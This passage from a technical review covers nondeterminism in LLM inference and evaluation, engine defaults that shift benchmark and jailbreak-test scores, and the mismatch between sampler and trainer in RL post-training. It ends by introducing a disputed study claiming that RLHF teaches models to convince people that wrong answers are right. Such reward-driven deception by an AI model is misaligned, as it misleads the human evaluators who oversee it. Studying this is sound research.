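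The company then replaced the kernels with batch-invariant ones, which add up each row in the same order however many rows the batch contains. Attention was the hardest operation to change, because it sums over all earlier tokens and a kernel with few requests has to split that sum among GPU cores. An ordinary kernel varies the number of pieces with the load, so it might divide 1,000 earlier tokens into four pieces of 250 or two of 500. The batch-invariant kernel fixes the piece size at 256 instead, so it divides them into three pieces of 256 and one of 232 whatever the load. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

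Batch-invariant kernels slow down generation. In a test with an 8-billion-parameter model and 1,000 short answers, standard vLLM took 26 seconds and the batch-invariant version took 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang that builds on the same kernels. Batch-invariant kernels make a model's output repeatable on one hardware and software setup, but another type of GPU or a new version of PyTorch can still change the text.

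### How often tokens are nearly tied

In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on three types of GPU and measured the gap in log-probability between the most likely token and the runner-up. At about 1% of positions the gap was below 0.1, which means the most likely token was at most about 10% likelier than the second.

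Changing the type of GPU in BF16 typically shifted this gap by 0.063. For small values, the share of tokens with a gap below x is roughly proportional to x, at between 6% and 17% per unit. Taking 10% as a round figure gives:

chance that one token flips ≈ ½ × 0.10 × 0.063 ≈ 0.3%

chance that a text of L tokens changes = 1 − (1 − 0.003)^L

The estimate includes a factor of one half because only a shift toward the runner-up can flip the choice. By this estimate, 59% of 300-token answers and 95% of 1,000-token answers would change. In the tests, the text differed between at least two GPU types for 31% to 100% of problems, depending on the model and benchmark. With FP32 arithmetic, the typical shift was more than a thousand times smaller, and the text differed for at most 0.5% of problems. Higher precision makes flips rarer in proportion to the smaller shift, but it never rules them out.

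Cooper and colleagues also found that a date in the prompt can cause differences that look like hardware effects. The chat template of Llama 3.2 inserts the current date into the prompt. When a round of tests ran past midnight, GPUs that would otherwise have agreed produced different texts for up to 37.6% of problems. An evaluator who reruns the same script a day later gives the model a different prompt, unless someone has set a fixed date by hand.

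Settings within a single engine can change a model's output, even on the same machine. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that changing only the attention code inside an engine altered the generated text for 39% to 55% of prompts.

### From changed texts to changed scores

A model's output can change without changing its final answer, so scores vary less than outputs. Yuan and colleagues tested four models on every combination of two GPU types (L40S and A100), two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 prompts. They ran each combination in three number formats. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy, in percentage points, across the 12 combinations with greedy decoding.

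| Model | AIME 2024, BF16 | AIME 2024, FP16 | AIME 2024, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.2 | 5.7 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.6 | 6.0 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The first two are reasoning models, which write long solutions before they answer and so have more chances to diverge. The length of their answers also varied. In BF16, the first model's answer to a given AIME problem had a standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens across the combinations, compared with about 210 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. This variation is a problem for claims that a training method shortens a model's reasoning.

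The largest standard deviation, 9.2 points, is about the maximum that independent errors would produce. If a model had an even chance of answering each of AIME's 30 questions correctly, its score would have a standard deviation of √(0.25 / 30), or 9.1 points. Twelve combinations give only a rough estimate, but for this model, changing the GPU or batch size seems to have affected the score much like sampling a new set of answers.

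The results with random sampling support the same conclusion. At a temperature of 0.7, the first model's average over 16 attempts per question had a standard deviation of 1.7 points across six combinations in BF16. With 64 attempts, this fell to 0.4. If each answer had an even chance of being correct, sampling noise alone would produce standard deviations of 2.3 and 1.1 points, so it is enough to account for both figures. With 64 attempts, FP32 had a larger spread than BF16, at 0.7 points, which would be odd if rounding added much to this noise. Yuan's group attributes the spread mainly to limited precision. Precision may well determine whether a fixed seed reproduces the same answers, but the resulting error looks about as large as the error from changing the seed.

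Full FP32 roughly doubles the memory and time the model needs. Yuan's group therefore released a patch for vLLM that stores weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 one layer at a time for the arithmetic. The patch uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of texts diverged with it.

### Seeds, clusters and evaluation frameworks

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) compared several sources of variation in scores, starting with the random seed. When nine reasoning models were each run with 20 seeds, scores varied by 5 to 15 points. The paper calls this a standard deviation, but it looks more like the gap between the best and worst seeds, since most of the standard deviations for AIME 2024 in its main results are between 3 and 7 points.

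They also ran the same models on five computing clusters with different GPUs. On AIME 2024, the average score over ten seeds differed between clusters by up to 8 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and up to 6 for a 7-billion-parameter one. With a standard deviation of about 6 points per run, each average has a standard error of about 2, so the best and worst of five such averages would differ by 4 or 5 points by chance alone. The clusters may have had an effect, but seed noise could explain much of the gap.

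Evaluation frameworks use their own prompt templates and rules for extracting the final answer. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran two models in both lighteval and evalchemy, keeping the hardware and sampling settings the same. One model scored 26.6 in both. The other scored 22.2 in lighteval and 17.7 in evalchemy, a larger gap than the 1 to 2 points they describe as typical. With three seeds, the standard error of that difference is about 2.6 points, so neither result establishes that the framework affects scores.

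Some published training gains did not hold up under careful evaluation, but others did. The developers of Open-RS, a group of small models trained with reinforcement learning, reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks. In Hochlehnert's ten-seed tests on AIME 2024, the three Open-RS models averaged 28.9, 31.3 and 29.7, against 28.7 for the model they were trained from. None of these gains exceeds noise. DeepScaleR, trained from the same starting model, averaged 37.0, more than three standard errors above that model's score.

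### Defaults inside the inference engine

In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) changed only the inference engine. They ran five open models on one H100 GPU at temperature zero, one prompt at a time, in FP16, and applied the chat template themselves so that the engines would receive the same text. The table gives accuracy for two of the models on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 grade-school math problems.

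| Engine | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| transformers | 78.47 | 90.83 |
| vLLM | 78.32 | 90.47 |
| llama.cpp | 78.24 | 90.45 |
| SGLang | 78.24 | 90.45 |
| LMDeploy | 73.54 | 90.45 |
| Ollama | 61.87 | 90.75 |

The DeepSeek model's scores on the best and worst engines differ by 16.6 points. Each score is an average over 12 seeds, and every standard deviation in that column is zero. An evaluator who ran the test 12 times using only Ollama would have gotten 61.87 every time and seen no sign of a problem.

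Two defaults caused most of the drop in scores. Ollama added a start token to the prompt even in the mode meant to leave prompts unchanged, and LMDeploy did the same for the DeepSeek model. When Pape and colleagues removed the extra token, Ollama's score rose by 7.35 points, and LMDeploy's rose by 4.70 points to 78.24, the same as SGLang's.

Ollama also applies a repetition penalty of 1.1, which makes the model less likely to reuse tokens that have already appeared. The penalty suits mathematics poorly because worked solutions have to repeat numbers and symbols. Turning it off raised the DeepSeek model's score by 11.67 points. The two gains add up to more than the original gap, so they presumably overlap.

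These are implementation details rather than drift, because the engines had these defaults all along and readers can't learn them from a paper that reports only "temperature zero". Among 2,257 conference papers that ran open models locally and released no code, Pape's group found that only 36% named the engine.

Smaller differences remained once the prompts and settings matched. Most engines save time by reusing computations when prompts begin with the same text, which changes how the additions are grouped. Turning off this reuse raised the DeepSeek model's score on GPQA, a set of 198 science questions, by 3.54 points in Ollama (a net change of seven questions) and lowered it by 0.51 points in llama.cpp (one question). LMDeploy also broke exact ties between tokens arbitrarily, while PyTorch takes the token with the lowest ID number. Making LMDeploy follow PyTorch's rule lowered the GPQA score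 by 3.54 points. Pape's group found no numerical optimization that consistently raised or lowered scores.

### Safety tests and model judges

Safety scores can also vary with the engine. On JailbreakBench, a test of prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, the share of attacks that succeeded against the DeepSeek model varied by 8.9 percentage points between engines. Llama 3.1 8B resisted nearly all attacks on every engine. A developer who reported that new training had cut the success rate of attacks on a model like DeepSeek's by 9 points would therefore need to show that the tests before and after training used the same engine.

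Pape's group did not trace the cause of the 8.9-point difference. The extra start token and the repetition penalty are plausible causes, given how they affected this model's performance in mathematics. Correcting those settings would remove the difference if they caused it. If the cause was rounding, a larger set of attack prompts would probably shrink the difference.

Published attack results are often hard to reproduce for reasons other than software. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) could not reproduce some of the success rates reported in the papers that introduced the attacks. It tested the attacks under its own conditions, so these failures are not evidence that software caused the differences.

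Preference evaluations add a second model, the judge, which reads two answers and picks the better one. The judge also runs on an inference engine, with its own template, defaults and rounding. If it replies with a single letter, rounding can change the verdict only when the two letters are almost equally likely, and these changes should favor both sides about equally. An extra start token in the judge's prompt, however, could affect every verdict.

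Replacing the judge is a bigger change, because judges rank answers differently. In the 2025 study of Pythia models on the summarization task, replacing GPT-4 as the judge with a small open reward model lowered the PPO model's win rate on the same outputs by 4.6 points. If a company updates a hosted judge without renaming it, a win rate can shift in the same way, and the evaluator may not notice. Rescoring a saved set of old answers with the new judge would measure the shift.

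For hosted models, Pape's group recommends recording the provider, the exact model name, the date, all settings and any version identifier the service returns. It also advises repeating important tests and treating results as valid for a particular time.

A model's name is not always enough to identify it. The MLCommons organizers exclude from testing any model used to create the attacks, but they noticed one overlap only after they had run the tests. For the next version, they plan to compare models by checkpoint (the saved weights) instead of by the name a service gives them.

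A reward model benchmark, which checks whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher, should be less sensitive to rounding. The texts are fixed, so one flipped token cannot change everything after it. In Huang's reproduction, for example, the rounding differences between left and right padding were so small that they could reverse the ranking only of nearly tied pairs. Wrong templates and misread positions matter more because they can change the score of every answer.

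### Two failures after version changes

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, records two cases in which an inference setup stopped working as before. The first involves speculative decoding, which speeds up a large model by having a small draft model propose several tokens. The large model then checks them together and keeps those it accepts. With one pair of models, the large model accepted about 28.3% of the proposed tokens. Under a later version of the SGLang engine, 0.5.12.post1, it accepted about 0.05%, with no error message.

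Verma warns that this was not a controlled test, because the original launch flags could not be fully recovered. The new version may have broken something, or the two runs may have used different settings. The book's summary of the case states that only a dependency changed, but no one can know that without the full set of flags.

The failure would also have affected speed rather than scores. When an engine implements speculative decoding exactly, rejected proposals leave the large model's probabilities unchanged, so an evaluation would have taken longer but returned the same kind of answers. The case shows how a large change can go unnoticed when nobody monitors the relevant number, but not that an SGLang upgrade changed a benchmark result.

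The second case is a clear and easily noticed example of dependency drift. AutoAWQ is a library that compresses a model's weights to save memory. After its developers archived the project, it no longer loaded with version 4.57 of transformers, and one of its kernels returned invalid numbers. Verma decided the kernel was not worth repairing and gave up on that method. Anyone who wants to check a score from a model compressed with AutoAWQ now has to rebuild an old environment or compress the weights with another tool, which may produce a slightly different model.

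### What averaging can remove

Rounding differences have no fixed direction, so their effect on the score shrinks as the number of questions grows, which is one reason the spreads in Yuan's table are smaller for MATH500 than for AIME. Repeating a greedy test on the same machine with the same batches does not help, because it tends to return the same answers with the same rounding. To average over rounding, an evaluator has to use more questions or sample at a higher temperature with many seeds. Hochlehnert's group recommends at least ten seeds for a benchmark as small as AIME.

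An extra start token, a repetition penalty, a different judge and a limit that cuts off long answers each tend to push a model's score in one direction. Testing with more questions and seeds makes the score more precise but does not correct this bias.

Running both models in the same engine does not always solve the problem either, because the same default can affect them differently. Ollama's extra start token lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by about 8 points but did not lower Qwen3 4B's, since Qwen's template does not use a start token. On GSM8K, Qwen's lead over Llama was 6.6 points in transformers and 16.5 in Ollama. Comparing a model with its fine-tuned version is safer if both use the same template, but training can also change how a faulty prompt affects a model. Checking the sampling settings and the exact tokens that reach each model would reveal both of Ollama's defaults before any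 scoring.

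## When the sampling software and the training software disagree

Differences between inference engines can change a model's weights as well as its test scores. Online reinforcement learning assumes that the model learns from its own samples. In a training-inference mismatch, the rollout engine (such as vLLM) and the trainer (such as FSDP) give the same token different probabilities even though they hold the same weights, so the samples come from a slightly different model.

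### An update with two policies

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain the problem with REINFORCE, the simplest algorithm of this kind. In theory, each update is

θ ← θ + μ · average, over answers a drawn from π(θ), of [ R(a) · ∇ log π(a, θ) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, μ for the learning rate, R(a) for the reward, and ∇ log π(a, θ) for the direction that makes answer a more likely. In practice, a different program handles each π:

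θ ← θ + μ · average, over answers a drawn from π_vllm(θ), of [ R(a) · ∇ log π_fsdp(a, θ) ]

For some tokens, vLLM gave a probability of 1 and FSDP a probability of 0. The team first suspected vLLM, whose newer engine did not report the exact probabilities it had sampled from. They patched it to report them and to compute its last layer in FP32. A later lecture, *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch In Modern RL Systems* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), reports that such patches helped but left a gap. The largest gaps were bigger when answers were longer and when the two programs divided the model among GPUs differently.

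Most tokens get nearly the same probability from the sampling software and the training software, but the exceptions can change the text. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* gives an example from Qwen3-8B. After "The problem states", the sampling software generated "that", while the training software gave the highest probability, 56%, to a colon and a new paragraph.

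A moderate gap between the two programs' probabilities can trigger PPO's clipping, as dropout can. Suppose the sampler gives a token a probability of 0.20 and the trainer gives it 0.27. The log-probabilities differ by 0.3 and the ratio is 1.35, which is outside PPO's usual range of 0.8 to 1.2. A program that uses the sampler's value as the old probability therefore clips this token before the model's weights have changed. Whether the token still affects the update depends on its advantage.

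| Trainer's log-probability minus sampler's | Ratio | Token with a positive advantage | Token with a negative advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.3 | 1.35 | Ignored | Counts 1.35 times |
| −0.3 | 0.74 | Counts 0.74 times | Ignored |

verl-omni's *Common Pitfalls* describes a case of this in a library for training generative flow models. With one engine option switched on, the program stored intermediate results in BF16, and the trainer then recomputed probabilities from them in FP32. The average ratio was below 1 at the first step, and all the clipping was on the lower side. With the option off, the average was about 1.

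Clipping can also stop a language model from learning an easy task. Hugging Face's *Defeating the trainer-generator precision mismatch in TRL* (2026) reports a test in which the reward was minus the length of the answer, so any working algorithm should teach the model to write short answers within a few steps. Training failed to converge with the default FP32 setting, and the developers traced the failure to "phantom" clipping caused by the precision gap.

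### An experiment that removes only the mismatch

When a run fails, the mismatch may not be the cause, because a poor learning rate or a flawed reward can produce the same decline. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* isolates the mismatch's effect with VeXact, a rollout engine whose token probabilities are bitwise identical to the FSDP trainer's. VeXact shares the trainer's model code and kernels, which are batch-invariant. The researchers compared training runs that sampled with VeXact to runs that sampled with vLLM.

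The first experiments used REINFORCE, which makes one update per batch and has no clipping to hide or distort the effect of the mismatch. The largest experiment trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, on mathematics problems using 64 H100 GPUs. The vLLM run improved at first, then declined after step 280.

| Run | Training reward | Score on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, before the decline | 0.574 | 0.293 |
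| vLLM, after the decline | 0.255 | 0.067 |
| VeXact | 0.753 | 0.534 |

Qwen3-1.7B, a smaller model without experts, was also much less stable with vLLM. This is strong evidence that the mismatch alone can ruin a training run, since the researchers say it was the only difference between the two setups. The size of the effect is less certain, because they report results from additional seeds only for their GRPO experiments.

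Those experiments used Qwen3-1.7B with four updates per batch. The training reward stayed at about 0.93 in the VeXact run. In one vLLM run, the trainer recomputed the old probabilities, and the reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and collapsed to nearly zero after about step 1,665. In another vLLM run, the trainer reused the sampler's probabilities, and the reward declined to about 0.4 but did not collapse. Training with VeXact was also more stable with two other seeds, with a Llama model and with a second set of mathematics problems.

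### Why both sources of old probabilities fail

A program can get the old probability in the PPO or GRPO ratio by recomputing it in the trainer or by reusing the sampler's value. Neither choice removes the error caused by the mismatch between the sampler and the trainer.

Suppose the next token is either A or B. The trainer gives each a probability of 0.5, but the sampler gives A 0.6 and B 0.4. Both tokens have an advantage of +1, so the update should favor neither. A small increase in the log-odds of A raises the log-probability of A at a rate of 0.5 and lowers that of B at the same rate. On the trainer's own samples the two effects cancel, but on the sampler's they do not:

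trainer's samples: 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0

sampler's samples: 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1

| Old probability | Weight of each A | Weight of each B | Push toward A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputed by the trainer | 1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Reused from the sampler, without clipping | 0.83 | 1.25 | 0 |
| Reused from the sampler, with clipping at 1.2 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.25 |

Recomputing the probabilities with the training software treats the samples as if the trainer had drawn them, even though A appears too often. Reusing the sampler's probabilities would correct this, but the ratio for B exceeds the clipping limit, so B drops out of the update. The resulting error in this example is larger than with recomputation.

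Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, call this unwanted push drift. They split the average update at one position in the text into two parts:

average of (R · s) = average R · average s + covariance of R and s

Here R is the reward or advantage, s is the gradient of the trainer's log-probability for the sampled token, and the averages are over tokens drawn by the sampler. The covariance is the useful part, because it depends on which tokens led to better results. The other part, the drift, is zero when the two programs agree, because the average of s is then zero.

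GRPO's advantages sum to zero over a group of answers, but the drift at each position remains. When the text so far is leading to a correct answer, the expected advantage is positive, so the drift pulls the trainer toward the sampler. After a mistake, the expected advantage is negative, so the drift pushes the trainer away from the sampler.

The error can build up because the sampler receives the trainer's new weights. If the trainer in the example learns to give A a probability of 0.6, a sampler with the same bias in log-odds will give it about 0.69. The trainer's target then rises to 0.69, although the reward never favored A. By contrast, supervised training on text from a different model can be stable despite a much larger mismatch, because that text does not change as the model learns.

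Another weakness of reusing the sampler's probabilities is that the optimizer improves the model as the trainer computes it, and the improvement may not carry over to the engine that generates the answers. The VeXact researchers tested this by checking whether the probabilities of past tokens had moved in the direction indicated by their advantages. During the first ten steps on grade-school mathematics problems, the probabilities of 17.3% of tokens moved the wrong way with vLLM, compared with none with VeXact.

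A common form of monitoring did not reveal the early decline in the recomputation run. The researchers tracked two estimates of KL divergence, −log r and r − 1 − log r, where r is the ratio in the loss. With recomputation, both probabilities in r come from the trainer, so r does not include the sampler's probability. Both estimates stayed close to those of the VeXact run over the first 700 steps, even though the reward was already falling. For a token with a gap of 0.3 that the update has not yet changed, r is 1 and both estimates are zero. Dividing by the sampler's probability instead would give a ratio of 1.35 and a second estimate of 0.05.

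A team can log the gap between the sampler and the trainer so that it doesn't go unnoticed. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* that this gap grew before training collapsed, which could make it an early warning.

### Corrections in the loss

Truncated importance sampling (TIS), the remedy that Yao and colleagues introduced for this problem, separates the correction from the clipping. The program recomputes the old probability for the clipped ratio, then multiplies each token's loss by

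weight = min( trainer's old probability / sampler's old probability, C )

With a cap C of 2, the weights in the example are 0.83 for A and 1.25 for B, which removes the push toward A. Several libraries, including verl, OpenRLHF and SkyRL, adopted TIS within weeks.

The cap is necessary because a few tokens can have very large ratios. In *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured the gaps in a mixture-of-experts model after training. Weighting tokens by their exact ratios would have raised their upper limit on gradient noise more than twentyfold. Mixture-of-experts models have more extreme gaps because a rounding difference can send a token to different experts. When Verma compressed the weights of Qwen3-30B-A3B to 4 bits, 31% of tokens went to a different first-choice expert, even though the part of the model that chooses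 experts kept its original precision.

Rejection sampling discards whole answers that have too much accumulated mismatch, so the model can't learn from them. In the VeXact experiments, combining TIS with rejection came closest to the matched run. Rejection worked better when its criterion only compared the trainer's old probabilities with the sampler's than when it also counted how far the policy had moved since sampling.

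As written, that rejection rule sums r − 1 − log r over the tokens of an answer and rejects the answer if the total exceeds 0.001. A single token with a gap of 0.045 reaches that limit, so the rule would reject nearly every long answer. The code may average over tokens instead, but someone who rebuilt the experiment from the formula alone would train on almost no data.

A small detail also mattered in Yu's work. The team used a tighter cap for tokens to which the trainer gave a high probability p:

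cap = 1 + λ(1 − p)

When p is close to 1, the cap is so near 1 that the program truncates rounding errors in the stored probabilities. The team avoided this by keeping 1 − p at or above 0.005 in the formula. Without that minimum, average accuracy dropped from 34.78 to 29.02.

The evidence on TIS is mixed. Yao's team reports that TIS improved training for a 32-billion-parameter model but had no consistent benefit for a 1.5-billion-parameter one, where the mismatch was smaller. In Qi's experiments, TIS delayed the collapse of a 1.5-billion-parameter model without preventing it. The length of training may explain part of this difference. Marek and Ryabinin argue that a mild mismatch can also destabilize training, but takes more steps. They had trouble finding natural setups in which the mismatch was severe enough to tell the best methods apart within a few GPU-hours, so they enlarged it on purpose.

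TIS also requires the trainer's old probabilities, which take an extra forward pass to compute. Qi and colleagues estimate this overhead at about 25% of training compute, assuming a backward pass takes twice as much compute as a forward pass. Under that assumption, the extra pass raises the compute for an update from three units to four, so it is a quarter of the new total and equal to a third of the old one.

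Marek and Ryabinin's own correction subtracts the average of s, which removes the drift without multiplying anything by a ratio. It added less than 1% to the running time in their software. It is less suitable when the sampler's weights are old, as they often are in systems that sample and train at the same time. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) compared the two causes of mismatch on a small arithmetic task. Each figure is the average test accuracy of three short runs.

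| Correction | Up-to-date sampler in FP8 | Sampler stuck at its initial weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Subtracting the average | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Subtracting the average, plus TIS | 46.0% | 32.0% |

Training reached 46.5% when the sampler used BF16 and the same weights as the trainer. Subtracting the average was enough to match that result with the FP8 sampler, but not with the sampler with outdated weights. The numerical gap from FP8 stayed about the same size throughout training, while the gap from outdated weights grew as the trainer's weights moved further from the sampler's. A correction that works in one laboratory's system may therefore fail in another's.

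Li and colleagues also identify mismatches not caused by rounding. An engine may sample from only the most likely tokens but report probabilities from the full distribution. Converting an answer to text and tokenizing it again can also change its tokens. Both problems disappear if the sampler reports the probabilities it sampled from and passes on the original token IDs.

### FP16 instead of BF16

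Qi and colleagues tried to reduce the mismatch at its source by switching both programs from BF16 to FP16. FP16 rounds more finely, so differences in the order of additions matter less. Before any training, the difference in log-probability over a whole answer was about 24 times smaller with FP16.

The team built a training set that a sound algorithm should master, so that a failure would be easy to interpret. They sampled 40 answers to each problem in a mathematics dataset from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and kept the 1,460 problems that the model solved between 20% and 80% of the time. They then ran several algorithms in verl and in Oat, another reinforcement learning library.

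| Method | Format | Highest training accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | BF16 | 73% in verl, 84% in Oat | Collapsed |
| GRPO with TIS | BF16 | 82% in verl, 88% in Oat | Collapsed |
| GRPO with answer-level masking | BF16 | 95% | Stable but slow |
| Basic policy gradient with importance weights | FP16 | 99% | Stable |

Answer-level masking uses one ratio for the whole answer and skips the answer if the ratio is too high. Its best score on AIME 2024 was 34%, compared with 39% for FP16. The algorithms performed almost equally in FP16. FP16 also helped in runs with a 14-billion-parameter model, a mixture-of-experts model, a Llama-based model, and LoRA.

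More accurate testing probably does not explain the gain. Before training, with a long token limit, the model scored 29.9% on AIME 2024 in BF16 and 30.9% in FP16. With a short limit, BF16 did slightly better.

Switching from BF16 to FP16 adds little overhead on current GPUs. FP16 cannot represent very small gradients, so the trainer multiplies the loss by a large number before computing gradients and divides the gradients by the same number afterward. Standard frameworks do this automatically. Very large models might still produce values too large for FP16. Keeping BF16 in the trainer and sampling in FP32 also stabilized training, but made sampling nearly three times slower.

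Later experiments confirm that FP16 reduces the mismatch, but their results differ on how much that helps. *Relax* (2026) reports a GRPO test on Qwen3-4B with different software, Megatron and SGLang. FP16 reduced the average gap in log-probability from 0.0122 to 0.0016. The FP16 run reached positive rewards after about 15 steps instead of 30, but the final rewards differed by less than 0.03.

*Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports results outside mathematics, on AppWorld, a set of tasks in which a model operates apps. Qwen3-8B's answers lost variety during training with BF16 but gained it with FP16 and a separate fix for rounding in the log-probabilities. The researchers made both changes together, so we can't tell from this result how much the format contributed.

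*Beyond Precision* (2026) disputes that FP16 is a sufficient remedy. In its experiment, the FP16 run collapsed much as the BF16 run had. Lowering the learning rate on a schedule triggered by answer length stabilized training in both formats. The mismatch may start with rounding, but the learning rate affects whether it grows large enough to destabilize training.

Another explanation for FP16's advantage is that many updates are too small to change a BF16 weight. *Closing the BF16-FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding* (2026) made the sampler and trainer agree and found that BF16 still learned more slowly for this reason. After the first round of training, 9.21% of the weights had changed in FP16 and only 1.16% in BF16. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026) names the same cause in its title. Qi's comparison changed both the mismatch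 and the size of the smallest possible update, so it cannot separate their effects.

The BF16 runs usually caught up later on test scores. A higher learning rate also closed the gap, but moved the model further from its starting point. FP16 seems to be a useful default for this kind of training, and there is good evidence that it reduces the mismatch and speeds up early training. The evidence that it prevents collapse or gives a better final model depends more on the setup.

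### Matching the two programs exactly

Two programs can produce results that are identical to the last bit if they perform the same operations in the same order. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes how developers achieved this between vLLM and TorchTitan, a PyTorch training library. They built on vLLM's batch-invariant kernels, checked every kernel the two programs used to compute probabilities, and imported vLLM's combined operations into TorchTitan. Inference doesn't require gradients, so they also had to write code to compute them.

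The measured KL divergence between the two programs was then exactly zero. In a demonstration with Qwen3-1.7B on grade-school mathematics, the matched run learned in fewer steps and reached a higher reward than a run with different kernels. The matched run was also 2.4 times slower when the developers announced it. The demonstration ran on a single machine that alternated between sampling and training, which is uncommon in large systems.

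The two programs still have separate copies of the model code, and the developers warn that any slight change to either copy would break the match. They planned to replace the two copies with one. Until then, anyone repeating a matched run needs the same versions of both programs that the original run used, because a routine upgrade of either can bring the mismatch back.

### Conflicting measurements of FP8

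Developers can be tempted to accept a larger mismatch in exchange for speed. Engines can store the attention data for earlier tokens, known as the KV cache, in FP8 to save memory. Verma tested this with Qwen3-14B on one H100. The average KL divergence from the unquantized model was 7.61 per token, about 150 times Verma's limit of 0.05, and the two versions assigned the highest probability to different tokens about 40% of the time. The FP8 cache was also 3% slower. Verma concluded that the FP8 cache was unsafe for reinforcement learning and did not train a model with it.

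A divergence of 7.61 is surprisingly large. It means that the unquantized model typically gave its tokens about 2,000 times the probability that the FP8 version gave them. Li and colleagues also used an FP8 cache, along with FP8 weights and activations, and found a gap of only about 0.02 per token. Their smaller models and slightly different measure seem unlikely to explain the difference, but a problem with the scaling factors that convert numbers to FP8 could.

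In *FP8-RL*, Qiu, Yu and colleagues (2026) recalculate these factors after every update because the weights have changed. They report that FP8 sampling, including the cache, preserved learning when they also used TIS. In their tests with FP8 for the model's linear layers, accuracy was noticeably lower without TIS. FP8 made sampling about 10% to 20% faster for an 8-billion-parameter model and 30% to 50% faster for a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. Marek and Ryabinin trained a 30-billion-parameter model stably for 800 steps with an FP8 sampler and no correction.

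Verma's result comes from one author's small test of a single configuration, so it doesn't establish a general finding about FP8. A nearby passage in the book also contains an arithmetic error, describing a divergence of 0.0055 as about 50 times smaller than 6.86 when it is about 1,250 times smaller. Still, the test shows why it is useful to compare probabilities before a run. The comparison takes only a few hundred prompts, and an engine whose most likely token differs 40% of the time needs attention whatever the cause.

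### What an engine upgrade can change

Runs that use the same named algorithm can optimize different objectives. Two papers can both report GRPO with the same reward and learning rate, while one recomputes the old probabilities and the other reuses the sampler's. One may also apply TIS because its library switched it on by default, as TRL did in v0.23.0. Even with the same loss code, a new kernel in the rollout engine can change the samples and the drift, though the researcher may see it only as an upgrade that made sampling faster.

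In Qi's experiments, the same BF16 version of GRPO peaked at 73% in verl and 84% in Oat. The team attributes the difference to the trainers, FSDP in verl and DeepSpeed in Oat, which produced slightly different mismatches between sampling and training from the start. Some of the 11-point gap may be seed noise. The team also had to fix a bug in verl's implementation of the algorithm first, so a reader who installed the standard version at the time would have run different code.

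These studies compare different engines, kernels and formats, but not two releases of the same engine with everything else fixed, so they cannot show how often an ordinary upgrade changes a result. Upgrades may rarely change the results of short runs on easy tasks. When Yao's team trained a 32-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics, it found that the mismatch might be negligible. Long answers, mixture-of-experts models and long training runs carry more risk.

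The evidence also comes mostly from mathematics and puzzles with answers that a program can check. The AppWorld and answer-length tests are exceptions, but neither uses a reward model trained on human preferences. Drift does not depend on where the reward comes from, so RLHF should be vulnerable too. RLHF answers are often shorter than mathematical reasoning, which should keep the largest gaps smaller, and a KL penalty may limit how far the errors build up. But a reward model could make the problem worse by scoring the strange text from an unstable policy too highly. Repeating the VeXact comparison with a reward model would show which of these effects dominates.

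Ordinary DPO avoids this route because it has no rollouts, but versions of DPO that generate new answers during training need a rollout engine. Even after ordinary DPO, the inference engine that serves users can compute different probabilities from those the trainer optimized, so the finished model may behave slightly differently from the model on which the loss was computed.

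## A disputed finding that RLHF teaches models to mislead people

An unreported detail can change what an alignment result means even when every library works as intended. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported that ordinary RLHF makes a model better at convincing people that its wrong answers are right. The paper appeared at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, in 2025. Three other researchers then read the training code and found that, in one of the paper's two tasks, the policy usually lacked the text it needed to answer the question, and the reward model never received that text.

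### The claim and the human study

Wen and colleagues distinguish whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time judges it correct, and what score it earns in training. The training score imitates human judgments, so it has the same weaknesses. A policy that exploits those weaknesses can gain a higher score and more human approval without being correct more often. They call this "U-Sophistry" (unintended sophistry) and contrast it with the misleading behavior that earlier studies produced on purpose, through prompts, training data or rewards designed to be exploited.

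The reading comprehension task used QuALITY, a dataset of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens. Each question was cut to two answer options, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to pick one and argue for it. The programming task used problems from APPS, where a program counts as correct if it passes every unit test for its problem (34 on average).

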